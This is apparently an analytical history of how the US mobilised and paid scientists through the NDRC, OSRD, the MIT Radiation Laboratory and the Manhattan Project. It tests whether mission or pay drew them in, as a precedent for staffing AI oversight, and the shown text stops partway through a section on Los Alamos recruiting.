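# How governments recruited scientists through mission, from the Manhattan Project to NASA, and what it implies for AI oversight

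## What would show that mission, and not pay, brought scientists into government?

Between 1940 and about 1970, the governments of the United States and Britain drew large numbers of scientists, engineers and executives into public work, first to fight the Second World War and then to compete with the Soviet Union. In 1940 the United States set up the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) to organize civilian weapons research, and in 1941 it placed the committee under a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The Manhattan Project, a secret wartime program, built the two atomic bombs that American aircraft dropped in August 1945, days before Japan surrendered. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and a year later Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on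 the Moon before the decade ended, and the crew of Apollo 11 did so in July 1969.

The usual explanation of how government recruited the best scientists of the day is that they accepted modest public pay because the cause was urgent. Writers assume this more often than they argue for it. In *Brain Drain*, the business commentator Scott Galloway (2025) says the Manhattan Project relied on hundreds of brilliant university scientists, many of them refugees from fascism, to build the bomb before Nazi Germany could. According to an opinion piece on the news site HeraldNet, highly skilled people choose government because its problems are uniquely challenging and because they want to serve the public. The writer's father left a better-paid private career and spent more than 20 years managing nuclear materials at the Department of Energy. Writers still compare new projects with Manhattan and Apollo.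 When the same department launched its Genesis Mission, an AI platform for science, in November 2025, a writer for Big Think asked whether it was a new moonshot in the spirit of those two.

If mission, and not pay, drew scientists into government, then a government that cannot match industry salaries might still staff AI oversight (testing, evaluating, setting standards for and regulating advanced AI systems) by offering people a purpose. The precedent is much weaker evidence for this if the pay was not low or the recruits had no better options.

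### What government paid

The civil service is permanent government employment under general rules on hiring, grades and pay. The modern US rules date from 1923. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1965) set out their principles: the duties of a job determine its grade, every department uses the same pay scale for the same grade, and one central agency oversees job classification.

*The Classification Act of 1923* set seven professional grades for scientists. A new graduate with little or no experience earned $1,860 to $2,400 a year. Someone able to plan and conduct original research independently earned $5,200 to $6,000, and the head of a major scientific bureau earned $6,000 to $7,500, the top of the scale. Every new appointee had to start at the lowest rate of the grade, so a department could not offer a higher starting salary to a chemist whom a company also wanted.

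Congress then left basic rates in the professional grades unchanged between 1930 and July 1945, according to the Civil Service Commission (1951), which administered the pay scale. Later raises were proportionally larger in the lower grades. From August 1939 to November 1950, consumer prices rose 78 percent, while the starting rate in the highest of the old grades rose from $8,000 to $10,000. That $10,000 was worth $5,620 in 1939 dollars, a real cut of about 30 percent. In the grade where pay had started at $2,000, a recruit lost about 13 percent. Real pay therefore fell most for senior people, who are the ones the common claim is about.

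The Classification Act of 1949, which replaced the 1923 law, put white-collar staff on a General Schedule of 18 grades, GS-1 to GS-18, with pay capped at $14,000. President Truman, in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the New Classification Act* (1949), said the act covered nearly half of the government's civilian jobs. Congress allowed only 400 posts in the three new top grades across the whole government, though agencies asked for 1,008. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which later became the core of NASA, asked for 24 and got 4. The Commission conceded that the rigid scale hurt recruitment in a tight labor market.

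Congress also kept making exceptions. Levine (1982) recounts in *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* that a 1947 law let the Secretary of Defense fill 45 scientific posts at $10,000 to $13,000. The 1949 Act did not apply to the Atomic Energy Commission at all. Menchaca (2026), in a history of federal pay for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes a recurring cycle in which executives demand flexibility and Congress restores uniformity. By 2009, agencies were hiring or paying many of their scientists under their own special laws, according to Stine and Brass (2009) in *Hiring and Pay Authorities for Federal Scientific and Technical (S&T) Personnel*. Because of these exceptions, the grade tables alone cannot show what a particular physicist earned.

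What could the same people earn elsewhere? The best measurement comes from just after the war. Shapiro and Wood (1951), in *Employment, Education, and Earnings of American Men of Science*, analyzed a survey of 42,000 scientists from mid-1948 that reached roughly two-thirds of the country's PhDs in the natural sciences. These are the median salaries they found for PhDs with a single type of employer:

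| Field | Colleges | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | $4,860 | $6,280 | $7,070 |
| Chemistry | $4,670 | $6,290 | $6,880 |
| Engineering | $5,700 | $7,400 | $8,000 |
| Mathematics and statistics | $4,760 | $6,830 | $7,350 |
| Physics and electronics | $5,040 | $7,400 | $7,350 |

For a professor, a government job usually meant a raise, about 29 percent across all fields and 47 percent in physics. Professors had a shorter working year and more chances to earn on the side, but this did not make up the difference in pay. Fewer than half of them reported extra income, with a median of $810.

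The pay gap between industry and government was wider among older PhDs. Among those under 30, the median was $5,560 in industry and $5,050 in government. Among those aged 50 to 54, it was $9,980 in industry and $6,800 in government. Physicists' pay appears equal in the two sectors partly because government physicists were older, by three years at the median. Between 45 and 49, a physicist earned $8,800 in industry and $7,750 in government. The phrase "modest government pay" is therefore fairly accurate in comparison with senior industrial scientists' pay, but hardly so in comparison with professors' pay.

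These figures are a poor guide to what a physicist gave up in 1942. The year 1948 was a boom year that followed two general raises in federal pay, and demand for nuclear physicists had pushed their salaries to record levels.

They also seem to conflict with a complaint by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed OSRD, since universities paid less than government. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (July 1945; National Science Foundation anniversary edition, 2023), he wrote that federal methods of recruiting, classifying and paying scientists left government under "a severe handicap" against both industry and the universities. Timing may explain part of the conflict, because the first general raise in 15 years took effect the month he wrote. But he was complaining about hiring and grading as well as salaries, and elsewhere in the report he praised universities for the intellectual freedom they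 gave. He was also arguing for public funding of university research. Still, his complaint is a reminder that people compare whole jobs, not only salaries.

### A decision rule

A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. A person joins if

P + M + A ≥ V + C

P is the yearly pay of the public job. M is the value of the mission, measured as the extra salary the person would demand to do the same work without its public purpose. A is the value of the job's other attractions, such as colleagues, equipment and the career it may lead to. V is the value of the outside option, the best other position the person could actually take, including the enjoyment it would bring. C is the cost of moving, spread over the years of service.

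A can be negative, since a scientist who hated forms would count them against the job. In a report for a board that Truman created in October 1946, the Advisory Committee on Scientific Personnel contrasted the regulation that a large government needs with scientific research, which it called "an activity most impatient with restraint".

Take a physicist with an industrial job that she values at $8,000 a year. All the numbers here are invented. Government offers her $6,000. She puts the colleagues and equipment at $1,000, the mission at $500 and the cost of moving at $500. The offer is worth $7,500 to her and she needs $8,500, so she declines. Three different changes would each bring her in:

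| Situation | P | M | A | V | C | Joins? | Would join with M at zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original offer | $6,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $500 | No | No |
| War makes the mission matter more | $6,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $500 | Yes | No |
| Government closes the pay gap | $8,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $500 | Yes | Yes |
| Her industrial job disappears and the next best is worth $5,000 | $6,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $500 | Yes | Yes |

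Mission is decisive if the person would have refused the same job at the same pay without it. To an observer, the last three rows look the same because in each one a good physicist enters government during an emergency. She may sincerely speak of duty in all three, since she always places some value on the mission, but the mission is decisive only when war raises that value.

Let D = (V + C) − (P + A) be the shortfall that mission has to cover. Mission is decisive when D is above zero and no greater than M. If D is zero or less, the job was worth taking even without the mission. Nobody can observe M directly, but the record can sometimes show D, and when a person joins despite a large D, M must have been at least that large.

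The rule's weakness is that its terms are not independent. If the first recruits come for the mission and later ones come to work with them, colleagues are the deciding factor for the later group, but those colleagues would not have been there without the mission. A fair assessment of any project may have to consider the first recruits and the later ones separately.

### Three tests

Applying the rule to each episode means asking whether the pay was lower, whether the scientists had other options, and whether they stayed after the urgency ended.

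Payrolls, appointment letters and contracts can show whether scientists gained or lost pay by taking government work, provided the comparison is with their own previous salaries or with people of the same age and field. Researchers also need to check who paid them. Most of OSRD's scientists worked under contracts with universities and companies and were never on the civil service scale, so its grade tables don't show what they earned.

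A scientist's other options are harder to establish, because an offer that nobody made leaves no record. Letters from the weeks before a decision are the best source, since they show what the writer was weighing before the outcome was known. For people who left no letters, military draft rules, university budgets and company hiring records show what was possible. A refugee physicist in Galloway's account who had fled Hitler had an unusually strong reason to want the Allies to build the bomb first, but may also have had fewer good posts to choose from than an established American professor. Both would have made him more likely to join, so the fact that he joined doesn't show how much each mattered.

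Whether scientists stay after a war is a rough test of mission's role, because mission (M) falls when the war ends. If mission had been making up for a real shortfall in pay, scientists should leave, and if they stay, something else was probably enough to keep them. But peace can also improve their outside options, as universities fill up and companies return to civilian work, so a wave of resignations may reflect better offers as much as a fading cause. Staying is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the difficulty of moving, which first discouraged scientists from joining, discourages them from leaving once their families have settled.

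Departures during a period of urgency are also evidence. Levine reports that NACA and its successor NASA lost more than 250 people in grades GS-11 to GS-16 between January 1955 and early 1960. Their median service was 11 years, and 73 of them went to just three companies. The median raise for executives who moved to industry was $1,000 to $3,000, when the starting salary in GS-15 was $11,610 under the *Federal Employees Salary Increase Act of 1955*. Sputnik was launched in the middle of this period, in October 1957. For the people who left after the launch, the space race did not outweigh what industry offered. How much this weakens the common claim depends on how many people in the same grades stayed, and on whether the losses slowed after Sputnik. Personnel files could settle both points.

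Memoirs alone cannot show that mission brought scientists into government. Memoirists know how the story ended, and a scientist who helped win a war has good reason to remember the cause more vividly than the salary. Even honest recollections tend to blend motives. The father in the HeraldNet piece did give up better pay, which is evidence of a shortfall in pay, but the writer credits people like him with two motives, hard problems and public service. Under the decision rule, the hard problems belong in A and only the service belongs in M. Memoirs also come almost entirely from people who said yes. Someone who weighed the same cause against the same salary and stayed at the university or the company is more likely to appear in a recruiter's file of declined offers.

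## How did the United States mobilize its scientists in 1940–1945 without hiring them?

The Army and Navy had their own laboratories before the war, but few leading scientists worked in them. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968) attributes this to poor pay, which Vannevar Bush also blamed, and to a lack of freedom. The book is the official history of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), and Bush wrote its forewords, so it largely gives the organizers' view. Bush's solution was to leave scientists on the payroll of a university or company and pay that employer for the work. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) reports that OSRD spent more than $536 million on research and development and engaged tens of thousands of scientists, yet its own full-time paid staff peaked at 850.

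### From a one-page proposal to OSRD

Bush had left the vice-presidency of MIT to run the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization. From 1939 he also chaired NACA, a committee on which the heads of Army and Navy aviation sat with civilian scientists. After Germany invaded Poland, he began to plan a similar committee for every other kind of weapon. He discussed the plan with Karl Compton, the president of MIT, James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences. In May 1940 NACA's secretary drafted an act of Congress to create the new committee.

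On June 12, 1940, as German armies advanced through France, Vannevar Bush took Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee, and Roosevelt approved it. The plan was easy to approve because Roosevelt could set up the committee by executive action, without an act of Congress, and pay for it from money that Congress was about to put at his disposal. Bush also promised that the committee would supplement the armed services' research without replacing it. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, welcomed the idea because he expected urgent orders for equipment to overwhelm his own laboratories.

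Conant agreed to join by telephone, after asking only whether the committee was real and whether Bush would head it. The members served without pay. Mission probably explains why these men volunteered, since the country was at peace and nobody could have compelled them. But Conant, Compton and Jewett went on running their institutions, so they kept their careers and salaries.

The NDRC began on June 27, 1940, more than 17 months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. It decided at the outset to contract for research instead of doing the work itself. According to Baxter, it turned mainly to universities because American companies were about to receive enormous production orders. It originally planned to let scientists work in their home laboratories. Most of them liked this, and so did university presidents who wanted to keep their staff together.

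The NDRC had neither the authority nor the funds to carry a device from research into development and production, according to the Library of Congress guide *Technical Reports and Standards*. It also did no medical research and coordinated only weakly with the military laboratories and NACA. Roosevelt therefore created OSRD on June 28, 1941, with Bush as director. Conant took over the NDRC, which became a branch of OSRD alongside a Committee on Medical Research. Congress began to fund the work through regular appropriations.

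### How a contract worked

The NDRC first had to find out who could do what. Jewett wrote to the heads of 725 colleges and universities to ask about their staff and facilities, and Conant sent a more detailed request to fifty institutions with extensive research laboratories. By early August 1940 the NDRC's staff had turned the replies into a directory that people called "the Bible".

A job usually began with a military need. Baxter recounts that at a meeting in Washington on October 3, 1940, the chemistry division heard that the Navy wanted a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in fliers' breathing equipment. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), attended the meeting. He spent several days considering which physical property sets oxygen apart from other common gases, settled on its response to a magnetic field, and devised an instrument that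 used it. Caltech then signed a contract to develop the device.

*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes the usual procedure. A section of specialists wrote a proposal with a plan, a cost, a duration and possible contractors. The committee voted on proposals at weekly meetings and Bush made the final decision, though an urgent request could go straight to him. To save time, the committee preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people, buildings and machines, and it gave little weight to cost or to spreading the work around the country. Contractors almost always started under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. In late August 1940 the committee approved chemistry contracts with 19 institutions, which had begun work by the start of the September term.

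The contract was deliberately loose. The contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and deliver a final report by a set date, and the government did not dictate the method. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that good progress would bring an extension.

The government paid universities under a rule of no gain, no loss. Geiger explains in *Origins of the Federal Research Economy* that the government reimbursed a university's direct costs and added some allowance for overhead, meaning costs such as buildings and administration that a university cannot charge to any one project. Reimbursing overhead was new, and without it a university would have lost money on every contract it accepted.

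The "no gain" rule covered the research contract, but a company could still hope to profit from production afterward. The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research*, published during the war when about 1,100 contracts were in force, gave the rule's underlying assumption that a firm should make its money from production rather than from the research that comes first. A company that helped design a radar set, for example, could hope for the order to build it.

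Patents were harder to settle. The first version of the contract let the government alone decide who would own an invention, and several companies refused to sign it despite the emergency. The work often overlapped with research they had already paid for, and they feared that the government might license an invention to their competitors but not to them. After long negotiations, the NDRC offered a different clause, the "long form", which gave the contractor the first right to patent and gave the government a free, irrevocable license for military and national defense purposes. This concession secured some of the companies' best researchers for the government. The original "short form" remained the standard for medical contracts and for large university laboratories where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff.

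### What it meant for the scientist

The scientists were employees of universities or companies, so they took no civil service examination. But they had to pass a government background check, take an oath and sign a statement that they had read the Espionage Act.

Civilian researchers led the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) at every level. Many were experts in their fields but had never managed applied research. Its division leaders were typically volunteers, according to Gross and Sampat.

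Many scientists did the work at their own universities. Others took leave to join a central laboratory on another campus. The laboratory paid them while their home university looked for a replacement. The largest of these laboratories, at MIT, aimed to keep people at roughly their old income, so it set the salary of an academic on leave according to what his home university paid, and it paid recruits from industry more.

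In an invented example, a professor earns $4,500 and would give up $500 a year to keep working on his own research, so his outside option, V, is worth $5,000 to him. The war laboratory also pays $4,500, and moving costs him $300 for each year of service. If the laboratory has no other attractions for him, he will join only if the mission is worth at least $800 a year to him. Had the government offered $3,500, the mission would have had to be worth $1,800. If he accepts the $4,500 offer, his decision shows only that he values the mission at $800 or more, and that minimum would be lower if good colleagues also attracted him.

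Scientists did give up their choice of subject. Most of them worked on problems they had known little or nothing about. Werner Bachmann, a chemist at the University of Michigan, recalled that his heart sank when Roger Adams and Conant, the president of Harvard, asked him to work on explosives. He agreed anyway, and within a year he developed a process that, by Baxter's account, saved the government more than $100 million. His case is better evidence than most that mission motivated scientists, because he took on work he did not want, though a chemist might also find it awkward to refuse a request from Harvard's president.

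Scientists who stayed off the federal payroll also lacked some of the protections federal employees had. On the night of June 8, 1942, two Navy blimps collided off New Jersey during a test of underwater flares, killing 12 men, five of them scientists. Kline and Dexter (2016), in *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices*, explain that the law compensating the families of federal employees did not cover these scientists because universities paid them. Bush sent Congress a bill to treat four of them as civil employees (the fifth had insurance), and Roosevelt signed it in March 1944, 21 months after the accident.

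### The MIT Radiation Laboratory

In September 1940 a British mission brought to Washington the cavity magnetron, which generated microwaves powerful enough for a radar set that could fit inside an aircraft. The NDRC's microwave committee wanted a single central laboratory to exploit it. The NDRC could not run one directly, so it chose MIT as the contractor and approved an initial $455,000 on October 25. The laboratory was named the "Radiation Laboratory" to disguise its work as nuclear physics.

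Nuclear physicists were also the people the laboratory wanted. Those who had built particle accelerators understood high-frequency electronics, and most of them knew one another. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the accelerator laboratory at Berkeley, declined to be director but recruited through his contacts. Lee DuBridge of the University of Rochester became director. At the end of October, about 600 scientists came to Boston for a conference on applied nuclear physics, and the organizers held private meetings alongside it. About two dozen recruits signed secrecy agreements and then learned the laboratory's purpose over lunch. The core staff had signed up by the end of the conference, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later MIT radar center.

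After that, recruits brought in people they knew. Isidor Rabi came from Columbia and brought two of his students. Louis Moose, a teaching assistant at Berkeley, joined in May 1941 at his professor's invitation, as he recalled in ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*. Gerald Tape, a physics instructor at Cornell, followed his colleague Robert Bacher there in 1942, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape*. Three cases are weak evidence about a staff of thousands, but they are consistent with colleagues being a large part of the attraction for those who came after the first group.

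Employers sometimes stood in the way. Ragnar Rollefson, a physicist at Wisconsin, says in ETHW's *Oral-History:Ragnar Rollefson* that before the United States entered the war, a colleague who had already gone to MIT asked him to follow. Wisconsin's president refused to let him go, telling him that MIT already had too many physicists, though Rollefson did join later. Because the system depended on universities lending their staff, any university president could block a recruit, at least in peacetime.

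The laboratory began work with about 20 scientists in November 1940, months before MIT and the government had a final contract. On January 4, 1941, its scientists used a radar set on an MIT roof to pick up echoes from the Boston skyline. In August 1945 the laboratory had 3,897 employees, including 1,189 scientists and engineers, and its staff came from 69 academic institutions.

The laboratory nearly ran out of money for salaries once, in July 1941, when Congress was late passing its annual appropriations. MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee the pay of the laboratory's key men up to half a million dollars. When that seemed too little, Compton went to John D. Rockefeller Jr., who personally guaranteed another half million. Federal money arrived soon afterward.

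Pay also caused trouble inside the laboratory. Salaries were based on people's previous jobs, so a large pay gap grew between former professors and former industrial engineers. Administrators worried about morale and began granting selective merit raises in 1942. Scientists who had accepted their old salary for the sake of the war evidently still minded if their colleagues earned much more.

### How much the scale can tell us about motive

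OSRD grew very fast. These are its budgets for the first three fiscal years, as Gross and Sampat give them:

| Fiscal year | Budget |
|---|---|
| 1940–41 | $6.2 million |
| 1941–42 | $39.6 million |
| 1942–43 | $142.5 million |

Before the war, American universities had a combined research budget of about $30 million a year, according to Time. OSRD placed more than 2,500 contracts in all, about 1,500 through the NDRC and 570 through the medical committee. Ten states received 90 percent of the money. MIT alone received $106.8 million, about 23 percent of OSRD's research spending, and almost all of its government work was on radar.

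Gross and Sampat assembled their data from OSRD's contract records in the National Archives. They credit OSRD-funded research with nearly 8,000 inventions, 3,000 patents and 2,500 scientific articles. In related studies, they found that the spending had long-lived effects on what Americans invented and where, and that it helped technology hubs grow. These findings cover what the research produced, so they don't show whether scientists joined for the mission or for other reasons, such as access to equipment.

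On recruitment, Gross and Sampat write that people generally took part in "a spirit of volunteerism". They rely on Conant and on Irvin Stewart, the NDRC's executive secretary, who wrote OSRD's administrative history. Both men had helped run the system they described, and Gross and Sampat warn that such insiders may have had policy agendas of their own.

According to Stewart, OSRD research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists by October 1941, as measured in the directory *American Men of Science*. These figures may include people who worked on it only part-time. The United States was still at peace, so most of the leading physicists had signed on before any American army was fighting. Conant later wrote that people outdo themselves when friends and relatives are facing battle. That cannot explain why these physicists joined, though it may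 well explain how hard scientists worked after Pearl Harbor.

Two explanations fit the date better. Many scientists expected war and feared what Germany might build, and OSRD's terms let them act on that fear with little sacrifice. The numbers don't show how much each mattered, because OSRD never tried recruiting the same people at a large cut in pay. The draft gave younger men another reason to join, because OSRD helped its contractors' staff obtain deferments.

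### Complaints about favored universities

The list of contractors invited suspicion. Compton was president of the university that received the most money. Conant's Harvard ran several war laboratories, and Jewett's Bell Laboratories worked on radar from the beginning. Bush kept his paid post at the Carnegie Institution, which could receive NDRC contracts, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. Critics called the creation of the NDRC an "end run" by a small group of scientists around the established channels, and Bush later agreed. The Naval Research Laboratory saw the committee as a competitor, and Bush got around its opposition by winning over other Navy offices.

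The organizers had expected complaints about concentration, and their main reply was that in an emergency work should go wherever people could start it soonest. MIT had a few scientists with microwave experience and was close to the sea and to an airport for test flights. Compton had reservations about hosting the radar laboratory and took no part in the formal decision. The host universities also did not fill the best positions with their own people. At the end of the war, only one MIT professor sat on the Radiation Laboratory's steering committee, and the radar-jamming laboratory at Harvard employed more people from California institutions than from Harvard.

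These are good answers to the charge that the organizers were enriching their own institutions. They are weaker against the charge of favoritism, because the NDRC recruited its leading scientists largely through its members' personal networks and could easily miss a capable physicist whom none of them knew. Baxter insists that the government spent the money to speed victory, not to aid the universities where the work took place. That was surely the intention, but if Gross and Sampat are right about the lasting effects on where Americans invented things, the places that hosted the work gained a good deal from it after the war.

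## What were Manhattan Project scientists paid, and why did they join?

University scientists usually got a raise when they joined the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan District, the Army engineering organization that ran the project, compiled an official history whose personnel volume covers the period through the end of 1946. According to that volume, university scientists probably received larger salary increases than any of the District's other employees. This is evidence against the story that they accepted low pay for the sake of the cause.

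The volume covers the project's research contractors except Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. The largest included the University of Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, and the University of California at Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence's laboratory worked on separating uranium. Their research contracts, like OSRD's, kept the scientists on a university payroll.

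### Why professors got raises

Universities traditionally paid low salaries, but for only nine or ten months of work a year. Professors could also earn book royalties and lecture fees, and they had academic freedom and prestige. War work took most of this away and demanded long hours all year. It also put professors alongside people from industry, who had always earned more. The Manhattan District let universities raise salaries to make up for these losses and to bring the scientists' pay closer to that of their colleagues from industry.

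Part of the increase was therefore twelve months' pay for twelve months' work. But the scientists also bargained, in many cases for more than the District's officials thought justified, and the officials agreed because the project could not succeed without the scientists. The officials had spent the war trying to hold salaries down, so they may have been quick to find a demand excessive, but they had little reason to invent raises they had approved themselves. Evidently, many physicists wanted both to beat Germany and to earn a better salary.

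The highest salaries went to people from industry. Anything above $9,000 a year needed special approval, at first from the Under Secretary of War and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, and later from the engineer in charge of the District. About 150 people, mainly process engineers, industrial specialists and managers, received between $9,000 and $26,500. The contractors needed them to design and run the plants that made uranium and plutonium. The top professional grade in the civil service started at $8,000, so the government could hardly have hired them directly without cutting their pay.

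### The University of California takes on Los Alamos

In 1942 the physicists designing the bomb were scattered among universities across the country. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, coordinated them with the help of John Manley, an experimentalist who traveled between campuses. Both men soon concluded that this arrangement could not work and that everyone had to be in one place. Groves chose Oppenheimer to direct the new laboratory, although Lawrence thought he was the wrong man for the job.

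*The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992) describes how the university came to run Los Alamos. In January 1943, the Office of Scientific Research and Development gave it a seven-month contract for $150,000, which the Army replaced with its own contract in April. Robert Underhill, the secretary of the university's governing board, knew only that the project would never employ more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. Neither he nor the board knew the project's purpose.

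Groves needed the university mainly for recruiting. He told its president, Robert Sproul, that he had a "big problem in getting good people", because most of the right scientists were already doing war work and, as civilians, were completely free to choose their jobs. Groves was trying to hire these scientists, so his account is unusually good evidence about their other job options. He also expected scientists to be more comfortable working for a university than for the Army or a company.

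The university had little to gain financially. Its overhead allowance on its earlier war contracts fell from 50 percent to 30 percent in 1942. When an accounting study later found that these payments had exceeded the expected costs by $2.5 million, the university assigned half of the surplus to pensions and returned the rest to the government. Seidel concludes that Lawrence and his colleagues offered their services out of patriotism, not for profit. According to Pelfrey's *History's Coils* (2018), Sproul intended from the outset to stop the university's weapons work when the war ended.

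### Why the scientists never wore uniforms

Groves wanted a military laboratory staffed by scientists with Army commissions, and Oppenheimer at first agreed, but his recruits objected. In another article, *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Seidel describes a meeting in a New York hotel on January 30, 1943, at which Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist then working on radar at MIT, pressed Oppenheimer about who would be in charge. Oppenheimer was slow to answer, and Bacher was horrified to learn that it would be the Army. Bacher, Isidor Rabi and the others present argued that military control would cause friction and damage morale. Their greater worry was that an order from above would bind the whole laboratory, which would lose its scientific independence.

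Oppenheimer warned James Conant, who oversaw the work for OSRD, that without civilian control he would lose the men from MIT and perhaps others who had planned to come. In February, Groves and Conant offered a compromise under which the laboratory would be civilian at first and its scientists and engineers would become officers no earlier than January 1944. Bacher accepted a post and at the same time submitted his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military. It never did, because Groves did not raise the matter again.

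The dispute shows that mission alone was not enough to recruit some of the people Oppenheimer most wanted. They would have stayed away under military control, even though the purpose of the work and the physics would have been the same. In the decision rule, military control would have lowered A, the value of the job's other attractions, by more than they were willing to accept.

### Salaries at Los Alamos

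Recruits received a memorandum about the site, which Los Alamos National Laboratory reprinted in 1983. It described the pine woods and the mountain scenery and then got down to pay and rent. A scientist already on an OSRD contract would keep the same salary. People who had done academic work but held no academic post would go on a scale based on their degree and experience:

| Qualification | Monthly pay | Yearly equivalent |
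|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | $200 | $2,400 |
| Master's degree, or bachelor's and one year | $220 | $2,640 |
| PhD | $280 | $3,360 |
| PhD and two years | $330 | $3,960 |
| PhD and four years | $380 | $4,560 |
| Maximum | $400 | $4,800 |

These salaries were modest but not a sacrifice by government standards. A professional with a bachelor's degree started at $2,000 in the civil service. Rent for an unfurnished apartment depended on the tenant's salary rather than the apartment's size, so a new PhD paid $29 a month.

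Established professors were paid under a different rule, which applied the principle of "no gain, no loss" to individuals. The laboratory matched their previous monthly pay. Because a university salary normally covered ten months, they received twelve-tenths of it for a full year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a professor earns $4,500 for a ten-month year and Los Alamos offers him $5,400. He values his free summers and outside fees at $700 a year and his own research at $500, so staying is worth $5,700 to him. Moving would cost him $300 for each year of service, so he needs $6,000, and the salary is $600 short. If the colleagues and equipment are worth $1,000 a year to him and he would give up $400 to avoid the isolation, the shortfall disappears and he would take the job even if it had no public purpose. If he cares nothing for the colleagues and equipment, the isolation raises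 the shortfall to $1,000, and the mission has to make up all of it.

Oppenheimer's salary was $10,000 a year. In September 1943 he wrote to Sproul about it, pointing out that in peacetime he had been a professor and "not a director of anything". Under the twelve-tenths rule, a professor would have needed a ten-month salary of more than $8,300 to earn as much.

Pay caused constant trouble at Los Alamos. Scientists from industry earned more than those from universities. The laboratory had to hire technicians without degrees at market rates, between $185.50 and $300 a month, so a skilled technician could earn more than the young physicist he worked for. Construction electricians at Hanford, the project's plutonium plant in Washington State, eventually earned $1.65 an hour, or about $343 a month for a 48-hour week, even without overtime rates. That was more than Los Alamos paid a scientist two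 years past his PhD.

For its first year the laboratory also had no approved way of giving raises. Its personnel director, the physicist D. L. Hughes, proposed a system in June 1943, but it was not approved until February 1944. Even then it had no provision for raises above $400 a month. The Army officer who could veto salary decisions worked in Los Angeles and had only a general idea of the laboratory's problems. Salaries became the laboratory's most serious personnel problem. The scientists complained but kept working, which suggests that something besides pay kept them there, though the younger men could have been drafted if they left. Complaints across the project eventually led to a committee on salaries, which reported in 1946.

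### What they did give up

President Roosevelt wrote to Oppenheimer in June 1943 to thank the scientists for accepting "the dangers and the personal sacrifices". They mostly sacrificed comfort and freedom. Isolation was perhaps the first requirement for the site because the work was secret, according to Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973). The laboratory stood on a mesa about 35 miles by road from Santa Fe, and heavy rain could close the shorter route.

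The first arrivals at Los Alamos found the housing unfinished and had to live on guest ranches in the valley. Robert Serber, Oppenheimer's main theoretical assistant, remembered the place as "the kind of mess you'd expect" (*Oppenheimer and his staff arrive*). Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes muddy unpaved streets, soot from the furnaces and a chronic water shortage. The town had one telephone line at the start of 1943 and only three until 1945. Scientists could not see relatives, travel more than 100 miles or mention a colleague's name in a letter, and from December 1943 censors read their mail. The Army lifted the restrictions on travel and outside contact in the fall of 1944.

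As some compensation, the town had a free school, a hospital and a maid service for working mothers. Oppenheimer also persuaded Sproul to waive a university rule against employing a husband and wife in the same department. He argued that work for qualified women would help morale and that, when both spouses were trained physicists, excluding one would be a waste. The waiver would have raised some couples' income.

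### Why a physicist would leave other war work

By early 1943 a good nuclear physicist was probably already doing war work, on radar or on another part of the atomic project. Patriotism in general therefore explains little about why he would go to Los Alamos. Either the mission there had to matter more to him than the one he already had, or the job had to offer something else.

Fear of a German bomb was the reason for joining that was specific to this project. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, wrote to his colleagues in September 1942 that the bomb would "bring disaster upon the world" if Germany had it first. He wrote this when nobody knew who would win the race, so it is better evidence than a memoir. But he also scolded his colleagues, complaining that they could lead a pleasant life in a pleasant city, with pleasant company and a pleasant boss, while simply doing their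 assigned tasks. If he was right, fear of Germany drove some scientists much harder than others, and pleasant company was part of the attraction.

The physics itself also attracted scientists. In a speech at Los Alamos in November 1945, Oppenheimer called the work "an organic necessity" and said that a scientist cannot stop such a thing, because he believes it is good to find out how the world works. He was speaking three months after Hiroshima to scientists who were wondering whether they had done right, and curiosity about nature was easier to defend than most motives. Curiosity belongs in A under the decision rule, because a physicist can be curious about fission whatever its public purpose.

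A third motive was loyalty to a group. Robert Wilson led a team at Princeton that was developing a method of separating uranium until Lawrence, who preferred his own method, had the project closed. Wilson recalled that they became "a research team without a problem" and signed up for Los Alamos together, like professional soldiers. They may have cared a great deal about the mission, but they also wanted to stay together, and with their project closed they had less to give up by joining. Manley found other groups that had been working on related problems equally willing to move.

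Security rules allowed only scientists to learn anything about the nature of the work before they joined. Administrators and technicians had to accept a job in an unknown place for an unknown purpose, and the laboratory had the greatest difficulty finding them. For most scientists, interest in the work and a sense of its importance outweighed the isolation. This rough comparison suggests that knowing the purpose helped recruitment, but scientists learned about the purpose and the physics together, so it can't show how much each mattered. Skilled technicians were also scarce everywhere during the war, which may explain part of the difficulty in hiring them.

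### Oppenheimer's recruiting and the people who refused

Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 traveling the country to recruit staff, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He told Conant that a small, isolated group needed "warmth and trust in personal relations", and that he could be sure of this only with men he had known before. Like the MIT radar laboratory, then, Los Alamos began with a network of friends and former colleagues.

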